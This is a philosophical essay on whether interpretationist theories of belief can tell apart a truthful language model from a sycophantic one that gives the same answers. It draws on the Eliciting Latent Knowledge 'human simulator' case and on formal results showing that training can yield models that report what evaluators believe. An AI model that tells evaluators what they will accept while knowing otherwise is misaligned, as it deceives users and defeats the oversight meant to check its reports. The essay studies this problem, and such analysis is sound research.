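# Interpretationism about language models and the problem of truthful and sycophantic systems that behave alike

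## What does it mean to say that interpretation fixes belief and meaning?

Interpretationism, also called interpretivism, is the view in the philosophy of mind and language that a system has the beliefs, desires and meanings it does because the best interpretation of the system assigns them to it. Philosophers developed the view in the 1970s with human speakers in mind. Several have since applied it, or a rival view, to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

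Interpretationism is hard to apply when a truthful language model and a sycophantic one give the same answers to the same questions. The truthful model answers according to its own estimate of what is true, while the sycophantic model answers according to its estimate of what its evaluator believes or will approve. Their answers match as long as the evaluator is right about everything that comes up. People who rely on those answers would like to know which model they have. An interpretationist starts from what a system says and does, and so must either explain how the two models differ or argue that they don't.

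### Meaning and what gives it

The problem belongs to metasemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* distinguishes two kinds of theory that often share a name. A semantic theory specifies what the expressions of a language mean. A metasemantic theory explains what it is about a person or group that gives their symbols those meanings, so two people can accept the same semantic theory and disagree about the metasemantic one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives an example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. It is a semantic fact that "+" means addition, and a metasemantic claim that it does so because of how a community uses it.

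The same split applies to states of mind. A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. The proposition is the state's content, and it determines what would make a belief true or satisfy a desire. Attitude and content can vary separately, and Chalmers shows why both matter. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system that represents a war might believe that one has broken out, or might have a war as its goal. Attitudes also come in degrees. Someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four.

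We already use this vocabulary when we describe the two reporters. We attribute estimates to both, and we say that one estimate rather than another determines each system's answers. A metasemantic theory of attitudes should identify the facts that would make such a description correct.

### What belief is and what shows it

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines interpretationism as the view that to have beliefs and desires is for one's behavior, verbal and nonverbal, to be suitably interpretable as rational in light of them. This definition says what having a belief is, so it goes further than the claim, which nearly everyone accepts, that behavior is good evidence of belief. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella probably thinks it will rain, but the evidential claim allows that her belief might be a state of her brain that usually leads to umbrella-carrying. In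 that case her behavior, conceivably all of it, could mislead an observer.

On the stronger, constitutive claim, having a belief consists in being interpretable in the right way, just as winning a simple plurality election consists in getting the most votes. A falling barometer, by contrast, is only evidence of a storm. The American philosopher Donald Davidson defended the constitutive claim in a remark that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, saying that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and that the same goes for the speaker's beliefs.

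Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take an intermediate position from the philosopher William Child. On this view, a thing has certain beliefs if and only if it is suitably interpretable as having them, but it is left open whether being interpretable this way is what gives it those beliefs. This is enough for their purposes, because they want to know whether artificial systems have beliefs at all.

If behavior is only evidence of belief, the two reporters could match in everything they ever do and still believe different things, and an investigator would have to look elsewhere for the difference. If Davidson or Child's in-between theorist is right, they can differ in belief only if they also differ in something that bears on their interpretation. Whether they can differ in belief then depends largely on what an interpreter may use, and the founders of interpretationism disagreed about that.

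### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson set out his version in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). He adapted it from his teacher W. V. Quine, who had imagined a translator facing a wholly unknown language with only the speakers' observable behavior and surroundings as evidence. Davidson's interpreter also starts without knowing what the speaker believes or what the speaker's words mean. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that this interpreter, unlike Quine's translator, can recognize when a speaker holds a sentence true.

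Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what the sentence means and what she believes. An interpreter who observes that she holds it true could work out either the meaning or the belief if he knew the other, but at the outset he knows neither.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives an example in which an interpreter notices that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining nearby. The interpreter assumes that the speaker can tell when it is raining and so believes that it is. Holding that belief fixed, the interpreter hypothesizes that "Es regnet" is true in the speaker's language if and only if it is raining. The interpreter then tests the hypothesis on further occasions and against other sentences that contain the same words. These tests rule out true but useless pairings, such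 as "'Der Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green". Both halves of that pairing are true, but the speaker says "Schnee" around snow. The interpreter keeps adjusting the attributed beliefs and meanings to each other until they fit together.

Interpretation starts from the principle of charity. In Davidson's version, the interpreter should assume, wherever plausible, that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true by the interpreter's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the principle into coherence, the idea that a speaker's beliefs should fit together rationally, and correspondence, the idea that in the most basic cases a belief is about whatever in the world causes it. For Davidson, an interpreter can withdraw any particular attribution but cannot interpret anyone without charity. The principle still allows for error, since attributing a false belief sometimes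 makes better sense of what a person does.

Davidson accepted that interpretation does not fully determine belief and meaning. Suppose a speaker calls emeralds "blue". She may mean *green* by the word and be right about emeralds, or mean *blue* and be wrong. Davidson thought that no fact settles which, and that the interpreter may choose either reading and stick to it. He compared this to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit to measure the same temperature. The comparison fits the reporters less well. "It answers with what is true" and "it answers with what the evaluator thinks" do not seem to be two scales for one quantity, since they lead to different expectations about what the system will say when the evaluator is mistaken.

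### Lewis and Karl

Lewis (1974) replied to Davidson in a paper with the same title, *Radical Interpretation*, and changed the problem. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asked how to "solve for the rest": Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same attitudes as he would express them, and the truth conditions of his sentences. The physical facts, which Lewis labeled P, cover Karl's movements, the light and sound that reach him, every material part of him down to the smallest, his whole physical history, and the causal and counterfactual dependences among these facts.

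Lewis's question was "how do the facts determine these facts?", and the all-knowing investigator is only a way to dramatize it. Nobody could carry out the investigator's task, and Lewis did not propose that anyone try. His question rests on an assumption he called a minimal materialism, that two Karls exactly alike in every physical respect cannot differ in what they believe, desire or mean.

Lewis used six principles to get from the data to the unknowns, and he took all of them to be systematized common sense. Two of them do the most to fix Karl's attitudes. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does. Ideally, each thing he does should have the highest expected utility among his options, where expected utility weights how much he wants each possible outcome by how likely he thinks it is. The other is Lewis's own principle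 of charity. In its crude form, which is close to Davidson's, it requires us to ascribe our beliefs and desires to Karl as far as the other principles allow. But Karl may have met misleading evidence or had a different upbringing, so Lewis thought it more charitable to ascribe to him the errors that we would have made in his place.

Lewis made this more exact by asking for a shared way of learning from evidence. Write *f* for a method that takes a life history of evidence and returns a set of beliefs. Some single *f* should satisfy both of these at once:

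*f*(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs

*f*(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

Similarly, there should be a common set of basic values that yields roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with Karl's beliefs. The match is only approximate because training can change both the method of forming beliefs and the basic values. Karl may, for example, have learned to distrust hasty generalizations or to like raw eel.

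The two versions of charity can give different results for a man whose teachers and books all told him that the sun goes round the earth. An interpreter who simply maximizes true beliefs has some reason to look for another reading of his words. Lewis's interpreter has no such reason, because we would have made the same error on that evidence. So on Lewis's account a system's past directly helps determine what it believes, and two systems that behave alike today could have different beliefs because they learned from different evidence.

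The remaining four principles concern language. The meanings of Karl's sentences should follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules, and a belief should stay the same whether we state it in his language or in ours. His attitudes should fit a convention of truthfulness, under which speakers try not to utter a sentence unless it is true and expect the same of others. What he believes should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy. A sycophantic speaker raises problems for the last two principles. It would say true things only to the extent that the listener's opinions were true, and its wish for approval might count as the kind of special reason Lewis had in mind.

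Lewis also thought that Davidson put too much weight on language and too little on what people's actions show. He preferred that the interpreter first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his history of evidence and all his behavior, treating speech as one kind of behavior among others, and then work out what his words mean. This order is harder to follow with a chatbot than with Karl, because a chatbot offers little behavior besides speech.

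Lewis allowed that several imperfect interpretations might balance the principles in different ways. But he would not accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about beliefs, desires or truth conditions. A proof that they could would convince him only that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

### Whether the inside of the head counts

The third founder, Daniel Dennett, proposed the intentional stance, a strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett held that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense.

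Chalmers groups Dennett with Quine and Davidson, whose interpreters work from behavior, and sets Lewis apart because Lewis's interpreter may use any physical fact, including facts about the brain. Lewis's version is therefore compatible with mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains an AI model by its internal states and computations. Lewis could only imagine having complete data about Karl, the person interpreted in his thought experiment. Chalmers points out that researchers can come close to having such data about an artificial network, since they can read off its structure, its activity and what it would do under other conditions.

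In 1974 Lewis included facts about Karl's neurons in P, but his favored method settles Karl's attitudes using only his behavior and the evidence he has met. It makes almost no use of the facts about how Karl's brain works.

Internal states play a larger role in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, which Lewis (1983) added to the paper. There an interpretation is a general scheme for a whole kind of creature, which assigns attitudes to individuals according to their total physical state at a moment. Lewis thought the scheme should do this by identifying particular attitudes with particular physical states. The scheme that best fits the principles across all members of the kind, including ways they might have been, is "ipso facto correct". This version of the constitutive claim takes internal states into account.

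Lewis explained the idea with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number stored in register 17, because of what that state does in the machine. If one calculator is made with a defect, so that the state doesn't have its usual effects, someone who studied only that calculator would have no reason to interpret the state as a stored number. Lewis held that the number is still in the register, because that is what the state is in the 58C generally. Likewise, Karl might desire fame even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would leave that desire out. The belief that governs behavior is, in Lewis's phrase, "in the head", and brain states and their causal roles determine it.

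Under this proposal, the two reporters could behave alike and still differ in what they believe, if a scheme for their kind assigns different beliefs to different internal states. But the proposal depends on knowing which kind a system belongs to, and Lewis admitted that this can be unclear even for people. Nobody has settled whether a language model's kind is its architecture, its family of related models or something wider.

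In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott defends Lewis's theory, arguing that several common objections rest on misunderstandings of it. Lewis's account differs from Davidson's in two ways that matter most for the two reporters. It uses a system's past evidence, and it allows internal states to count in interpreting the system.

### The main rivals

Other theorists of content start from a single inner state and ask what it represents, without first asking which beliefs would make the whole system reasonable. Chalmers lists several families:

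- Informational theorists hold that a state represents whatever it carries information about, in the sense of reliably varying with it.
- Causal theorists hold that it represents whatever normally causes it.
- Teleological theorists hold that it represents what it has the function of tracking, where a history of evolution or learning supplies the function.
- Conceptual-role theorists hold that its content comes from its part in inference and its links with other concepts.

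Several of these theories are externalist, meaning that content depends partly on a system's surroundings or history.

An old problem for the causal theory also applies to the reporters. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a frog with a neural state that flies usually trigger and bees sometimes do. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents *fly or bee*, and the frog can never be mistaken. Teleological theorists answer that the state has the function of detecting flies, so a bee that triggers it produces an error. The same problem arises for a language model with an internal state that becomes active whenever a statement is both true and accepted by the evaluator. If the model has never encountered a case where truth and acceptance diverge, correlation alone cannot determine which of them the state represents.

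### How developers train a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of connected units in which every connection has a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner divide the training of a chatbot into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict text. It receives a stretch of text broken into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token given the ones before:

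P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. A program compares the prediction with the actual next token, measures the error and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over text that often runs to trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Because training measures success by fit to the text, a model scores well when it predicts a mistake that writers commonly repeat.

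The second stage, posttraining, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example prompts with suitable responses. Then they collect human rankings of responses and adjust the model toward the kind that people rank higher. The goal is an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless.

However, a ranking records which answer a rater preferred, and training adjusts the model's weights according to that ranking. Suppose a rater is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The rater will prefer the answer "Sydney" to "Canberra", so the weights move slightly toward "Sydney". The same thing can happen when a rater cannot check a long technical argument and prefers the one that sounds more convincing, or when a rater who wrote an essay prefers the review that praises it. In each case, training favors the agreeable answer over the truthful one, although nobody intended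 to reward flattery.

Fine-tuning on human preferences also matters to teleological theorists, who use a system's history to determine the functions of its states. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that this fine-tuning can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. But if functions come from what training rewarded, and training rewarded whatever raters approved, then some of those states might equally have the function of carrying information about the raters.

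Ranking doesn't have to produce a sycophant. Careful raters who know their subject will prefer true answers most of the time. But when they are right, a model that estimates the truth and a model that estimates their opinion give the same answer and earn the same rank, so the rankings provide no reason to adjust the weights toward either model.

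## How alike can a truthful and a sycophantic reporter be?

The AI safety researchers Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the two reporters in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They asked how developers could train an AI system to tell them what it knows when the developers cannot check its answers.

### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the building by searching through possible sequences of actions. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after each sequence, and people judge whether the forecast video looks good. Some sequences lead to a good video for a bad reason, such as a thief replacing the diamond with a convincing fake. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to take the theft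 into account somewhere in its calculations, even though the video doesn't show it.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that can read the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what lies at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator would then find the diamond's position and pick the matching description. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is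 gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

The direct translator corresponds to the truthful reporter. The human simulator corresponds more loosely to the sycophantic one, because it calculates a person's opinion but need not want that person's approval.

### Why training on checked answers rewards both

Developers train a reporter on questions that people have answered. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers depart from the people's answers. Write *H*(*x*) for the answer a person gives to question *x*, and *K*(*x*) for the answer that the predictor's calculations support. The human simulator answers *H*(*x*) and the direct translator answers *K*(*x*). If each mismatch costs one unit, then:

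loss of the human simulator = 0

loss of the direct translator = the number of training questions on which *K*(*x*) ≠ *H*(*x*)

A sensible developer will train only on questions that are easy enough for people to answer correctly. If the predictor is also right about them, *K*(*x*) equals *H*(*x*) on every question and both reporters have zero loss. The same tie arises when well-informed raters rank a chatbot's answers. Christiano and colleagues think it is not obvious which of the two reporters training would produce. Human mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator copies them while the direct translator is penalized for correct answers. Christiano and colleagues see several promising ways to reduce such mistakes, such as an AI critic that points out a human judge's possible errors. They regard the tie under perfect labels as the more fundamental obstacle.

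*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves results of this kind in a formal model. In the model, an agent is honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, which makes it a truthful reporter in the sense used here. An honest agent can still be wrong, as when a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their bad calls. The alternative to the honest agent is the "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator believes.

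One theorem shows that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict, every agent that earns the best possible score however conditions change is an evaluation simulator. The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator in this case if the method does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. Even if every label is right, an agent could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These two policies give different answers when the code's faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

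The second theorem shows that there is a risk, but not how large it is. Real training methods may not be indifferent between reporters, since they can favor simpler or faster models. Christiano and colleagues considered whether a preference for simplicity would favor a direct translator over a human simulator. It might, because the translator needs something like a dictionary between two sets of concepts, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator becomes simpler once the predictor is large enough. They found a similar counterexample to each of their other proposals, but still thought that any solution would need to use information beyond the reporter's behavior.

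### Three grades of agreement

Two systems are predictively equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. An input here is everything the system receives, including the earlier conversation and whatever users say about themselves. The set can be small or large, which gives three grades of equivalence:

- The systems agree on all tested inputs.
- They agree on all inputs that will occur, in testing or in use.
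- They agree on all possible inputs, including those that nobody will ever enter.

If an evaluator is right about 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a truthful reporter and a sycophantic one will give the same answer to those 900 and opposite answers to the other 100. This assumes that the truthful reporter's estimates are all correct and that the sycophantic reporter always knows what the evaluator thinks. A developer who tests only the 900 will find no difference between them. Drawing 20 questions at random from the full 1,000 leaves about a 12% chance of missing all of the 100, and drawing 50 leaves less than half a percent.

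If the evaluator also marks the answers, the sycophantic reporter scores 1,000 and the truthful one scores 900. The scores differ, but they make the sycophantic reporter look more accurate. To tell which reporter is truthful, the developer needs an independent way of learning the truth about at least a few of the 100 questions on which they differ.

The evaluator's mistakes make the two reporters answer differently only if the sycophantic one can predict them. Friedl and colleagues distinguish learnable mistakes from noisy ones, which nobody can predict. Suppose the evaluator knows the subject but gets 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong through random slips. The sycophantic reporter's best guess for each question is that the evaluator will get it right, so it gives the true answer to all 1,000, as the truthful reporter does. But if the evaluator is always wrong about Australian geography, the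 sycophantic reporter can learn this and give false answers on that subject.

The truthful reporter can be wrong too. If it is mistaken about 50 questions, 30 among the evaluator's 900 correct answers and 20 among the 100 errors, the two reporters differ on 110 questions. These are the 30 that only the truthful reporter gets wrong and the 80 that the evaluator gets wrong but the truthful reporter gets right. On the 20 that the evaluator and the truthful reporter both get wrong, the two reporters give the same false answer, so a false answer alone does not identify the sycophant. In general, two reporters with the same information differ wherever the estimate of the truth differs from the estimate of the evaluator's opinion.

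In the simpler case, suppose nobody ever asks any of the 100 separating questions. The reporters then agree on all inputs that will occur, but they would still answer differently if someone asked one of those questions. An interpreter limited to actual behavior cannot use that difference. Lewis's interpreter can, because Lewis included counterfactual dependences in the data about Karl. The difference would disappear only if the reporters agreed on all possible inputs.

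### Ordinary sycophancy is easy to detect

The sycophancy that users notice in chatbots does not reach even the lowest grade of likeness once a tester keeps a question fixed and changes the opinion the user states. For example, the tester can ask for the capital of Australia once with "I think it's Canberra" and once with "I think it's Sydney". *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a test of this sort. It keeps only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the answer options swap places, then counts how many of those answers flip in response to at least one stated wrong opinion. A challenge with no stated opinion can also flip answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks.

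A truthful reporter may also change its answer after hearing the user's opinion, because it may treat that opinion as evidence. It should do so if the user is likely to know the answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) separates how far a claim moves a model's answer from how firmly the model held that answer. When a user objected and named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A reporter that was weighing the objection as evidence should have given up loosely held answers more often.

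### Could a sycophant agree on every possible input?

A sycophant would be harder to catch if it ignored users' stated opinions and reported what a well-informed evaluator would conclude. Christiano and colleagues arrived at such reporters while trying to design better tests. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. If the watcher doesn't think of it, a reporter that simulates the watcher gives the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a watcher who checks all 100 passes the test. If AI assistants then teach people new science so that they can label harder cases, a reporter that simulates these better-informed people also passes.

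Each improvement in the tests rules out one simulator but not a simulator of someone who knows more. If this continued until the simulated evaluator knew everything the predictor knows and reasoned perfectly from it, the simulator would give the same answers as the direct translator to every question. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) turns a related idea into a training method, in which developers train a model on evaluation standards of varying quality, hoping that in deployment it will draw on what it knows about an ideal evaluator.

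A sycophant could also reach full agreement by treating its actual evaluator as infallible. Let *A* be the proposition that the evaluator accepts *p*. If the sycophant is certain, whatever input *x* it receives, that *A* is true exactly when *p* is, then:

credence in *p* given *x* = credence in *A* given *x*

An agent with these credences gives the same answers whether it aims at truth or at acceptance. Friedl and colleagues describe a real-world counterpart, a referee who earns a reward for each correct call. An infallible video review checks every call after the match, so the referee's best policy is to make the call that seems most likely to be true.

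But this route produces a match only with a truthful reporter that has the same faith in the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator writes, "I'm sure the capital of Australia is Sydney." A reporter certain that the evaluator is infallible has to conclude either that Sydney is the capital or that the evaluator doesn't mean it. A truthful reporter with the same certainty reasons the same way and may also answer "Sydney". A truthful reporter that knows people make mistakes answers "Canberra", so it differs from both.

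A sycophant can agree with a truthful reporter on all possible inputs, but only under unusual conditions. For a developer worried about a stolen diamond, a simulator of a perfectly informed evaluator would be harmless, because it would report the theft whenever the direct translator did. The practical danger comes from reporters that agree on the tested inputs and differ later. Full agreement is mainly a problem for theories of belief and meaning, which need to account for whether the two reporters still differ.

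### Trading belief against desire

An interpreter can also start with a single pattern of answers and ask which beliefs and desires would explain it. Under Lewis's Rationalization Principle, an agent should ideally pick the report with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of a report = sum over possible states of (credence in the state × utility of making the report in that state)

Suppose a system has to report "*p*" or "not *p*", and the evaluator will accept exactly one of the two. Here are two interpretations of a system that reports "*p*":

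| | Truthful interpretation | Sycophantic interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that *p* is true | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Credence that the evaluator will accept "*p*" | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| What has utility 1 (anything else has 0) | a true report | an accepted report |
| Expected utility of reporting "*p*" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of reporting "not *p*" | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both interpretations predict the report "*p*", and by the same margin. On the sycophantic interpretation, the system thinks *p* is probably false, but its credence in *p* could be any number without affecting the report, because what it wants doesn't depend on whether *p* is true.

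For any truthful reporter, we can describe a sycophantic one that makes the same report on every possible input. For each input, the sycophant's credence that the evaluator will accept "*p*" equals the truthful reporter's credence in *p*. Neither has to regard the evaluator as infallible, but the sycophant may need some very odd beliefs about people. If the truthful reporter says "Canberra" to an evaluator who has just insisted on Sydney, the matching sycophant must believe that this evaluator will accept "Canberra". Whether an interpreter may reject the sycophantic interpretation because it makes the system unreasonable depends on the principles that govern interpretation, such as charity.

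Decision theorists know a more general form of this problem. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown how to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices, given certain axioms. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, sets out why the derivation fails to fix the probabilities if the utility of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. For any state to which both *p* and *q* give some probability:

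*p*(state) × utility = *q*(state) × [*p*(state) ÷ *q*(state) × utility]

We can therefore replace credences *p* with different credences *q* and adjust the utilities to compensate. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in dry weather, and gives correct forecasts a utility of 1 and incorrect ones 0. Forecasting rain then has an expected utility of 0.8, and forecasting dry weather has 0.2. We get the same expected utilities if we describe the forecaster as having a credence of 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather, and give a correct forecast of rain a utility of 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 and a correct forecast of dry weather a utility of 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3. Under this second description, the forecaster expects a dry day but still says "rain", perhaps because the audience minds getting wet more than carrying an umbrella unnecessarily.

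Baccelli points out that the swap leaves desires better determined than beliefs. It changes how much a correct forecast matters to the forecaster in each kind of weather, but the forecaster still prefers a correct one in both. This protects the distinction between wanting truth and wanting approval only if we have already settled which outcomes the agent is choosing between. But when the evaluator is right, a true report and an accepted report are the same event under two descriptions.

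An agent that can do more than answer questions may reveal more. We could offer the two agents in the table a choice between a bet that pays a prize if *p* is true and a bet that pays the same prize if the evaluator accepts "*p*". If both want only the prize, the truthful agent takes the first bet and the sycophantic agent takes the second. But telling them apart this way assumes that the prize is worth the same to them in every state, and Baccelli's swap shows that choices alone cannot establish this.

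Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, when they tested whether a language model's stated probabilities explain its decisions. If a system's utility may depend on the input as well as on the action and the state of the world, any behavior counts as rational, because we can say that the system prefers whatever it does on that input without attributing to it any beliefs about the world. Yamin and colleagues exclude such utilities by stipulation and count whatever carries information about the world as part of the system's belief.

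That restriction let Yamin and colleagues run informative tests without looking inside the model. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, asked them to choose an action. If the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model has, its choices should not help predict who is ill once that probability is known. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of disease and treats 40 of them, and the treated patients are ill much more often than the rest. No nearly rational agent that believed its own stated probabilities would act like that. Yamin and colleagues found discrepancies of this kind in medical tasks, though small ones in the strongest models. Such a test could expose a sycophant that tells evaluators what they expect to hear but acts on a better estimate. The test can't be used on a system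 that only answers questions, and it may miss a sycophant that seeks approval in its actions too.

### Belief, aim and meaning

Even when two reporters do differ, the difference can lie in what they believe about the world, in what they aim at, or in what their words mean. Suppose that a thief has swapped the diamond for a perfect fake. A truthful reporter with access to the predictor's calculations says that the diamond is gone. Three other reporters all say "The diamond is in the room", for different reasons:

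| Difference from the truthful reporter | What it believes | What it aims to give | What its answer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The diamond is in the room | A true answer | The diamond is in the room |
| Aim | The diamond is gone | An answer you will accept | The diamond is in the room |
| Meaning | The diamond is gone | A true answer | You would accept that the diamond is in the room |

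The reporter with a different belief is sincere and mistaken. Its training may have taught it the evaluators' errors as facts. Christiano and colleagues largely set this possibility aside because both of their reporters draw on the same predictor, and there is good reason to think that a predictor that correctly forecasts the results of a theft knows about the theft. One of their informal signs of knowledge is a feature of the system's computation that reliably varies with the fact and helps the system do its task better. A chatbot usually has no separate predictor whose success would show that it knows better than it says, so a difference in belief remains possible.

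When people call a system sycophantic, they usually mean that its aim differs from a truthful system's. The sycophantic reporter knows that the diamond is gone but says it is still there because that answer will be accepted. Friedl and colleagues explain how training can fail to determine which aim a system acquires. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in all the conditions it contains. An agent trained there can come to pursue either goal.

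The reporter whose words have a different meaning gives an answer that is true by its own standards, since a person watching the video would accept that the diamond is in the room, so it isn't lying. Christiano and colleagues raised this possibility for language models. If models become harder to understand as they improve, it will become less clear whether a model is saying what it believes or only predicting what a person would say. "Predicting what a person would say" describes a human simulator at least as well as "flatterer" does.

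Some sentences would help to detect a difference in meaning. A truthful reporter could say, "The diamond is gone, but you would never accept that." A reporter that uses "The diamond is gone" to mean that you would accept that it is gone could never sincerely say this, because it would be contradicting itself. A reporter that seeks approval would also avoid the sentence, because the evaluator would reject it. An investigator could tell the last two reporters apart by convincing them that nobody will ever evaluate their answers. The approval-seeker would then have no reason to say that the diamond is there, while the other reporter's words would still mean what they did before.

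These tests work only if the reporters answer at least one input differently. If they agree on every possible input, an interpreter can explain the same answers by attributing different beliefs, aims or meanings, offsetting a change in one with a change in another. Davidson's interpreter had to work out belief and meaning together for the same reason. Any reason to prefer one explanation of identical answers would have to come from the systems' internal states, their training histories, or a principle that ranks some interpretations above others.

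## Does Dennett's intentional stance tell the two reporters apart?

Dennett judged an interpretation by how well it predicts behavior. If attributing certain beliefs to a system lets us predict what it will do, and no other feasible method does as well, then for Dennett the system really has those beliefs. By this test, the truthful and the sycophantic reporter differ in their beliefs or aims only if attributing different ones to them would improve someone's predictions.

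### Three ways to predict a system

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) describes the three strategies, or stances, that Dennett distinguished. From the physical stance, we treat a system as a mechanism and work out its next state from the laws of physics. This always works in principle but is practical only for fairly simple systems. From the design stance, we assume that a system has a function and will carry it out, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. Evolution counts as a designer, so we can also take this stance toward a heart.

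We take the intentional stance toward a system by asking which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given what it can perceive, its needs and its history. We then predict that it will do what is rational given those beliefs and desires. A dehydrated animal ought to want water, and if it can see a pond, it ought to believe there is water there. So we expect it to walk to the pond, though we can't say how fast or by which route.

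The intentional stance is worth taking only when it gives us predictions that we could not feasibly get from the physical or design stance. For example, someone playing against a chess computer cannot trace its electronics, and knowing that engineers built it to play chess is not enough to work out its next move. The player has to ask what the machine wants to capture and which threats it has noticed.

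Dennett also warned against attributing more specific beliefs than prediction requires. We can treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady, but it can't tell a room from a fish tank. It therefore believes only that something has too much of some property, not that the room is too hot.

### Beliefs as patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued for a mild realism about beliefs of this kind, rather than treating them as only useful fictions. He compared them to centers of gravity, which can't be found by cutting an object open but are real enough to rely on in calculations.

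Dennett explained what makes a pattern real with six printed frames of 900 dots each. A program had printed the same five black bars in every frame, but with random noise that spoiled some frames more than others. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, a shorter message is "ten rows of ninety: ten black, then ten white, and so on", followed by a list of exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. With enough noise, the list of exceptions becomes so long that the description is no longer shorter. Dennett thought there was then no pattern to discern, even though the same program had printed the frame.

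To connect this with belief, he turned to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could predict what it will do by calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by treating the whole array as a chess player and working out its best move. The second method takes far less calculation, though it will sometimes be wrong. We save as much effort when we predict that a person will duck if we throw a brick, without tracing the light into her eyes and the signals through her nerves.

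Two people can find different patterns in the same data because a pattern doesn't have to fit the data perfectly. Dennett imagined Brown and Jones interpreting a woman named Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes predict different actions, from what she will order at dinner to whether she will take her own life. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and each treats his own misses as noise. Dennett held that if neither can use these results to improve his interpretation, no deeper fact makes one interpretation the correct account of what Ella believes. He rejected Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to temperature scales because switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change any predictions.

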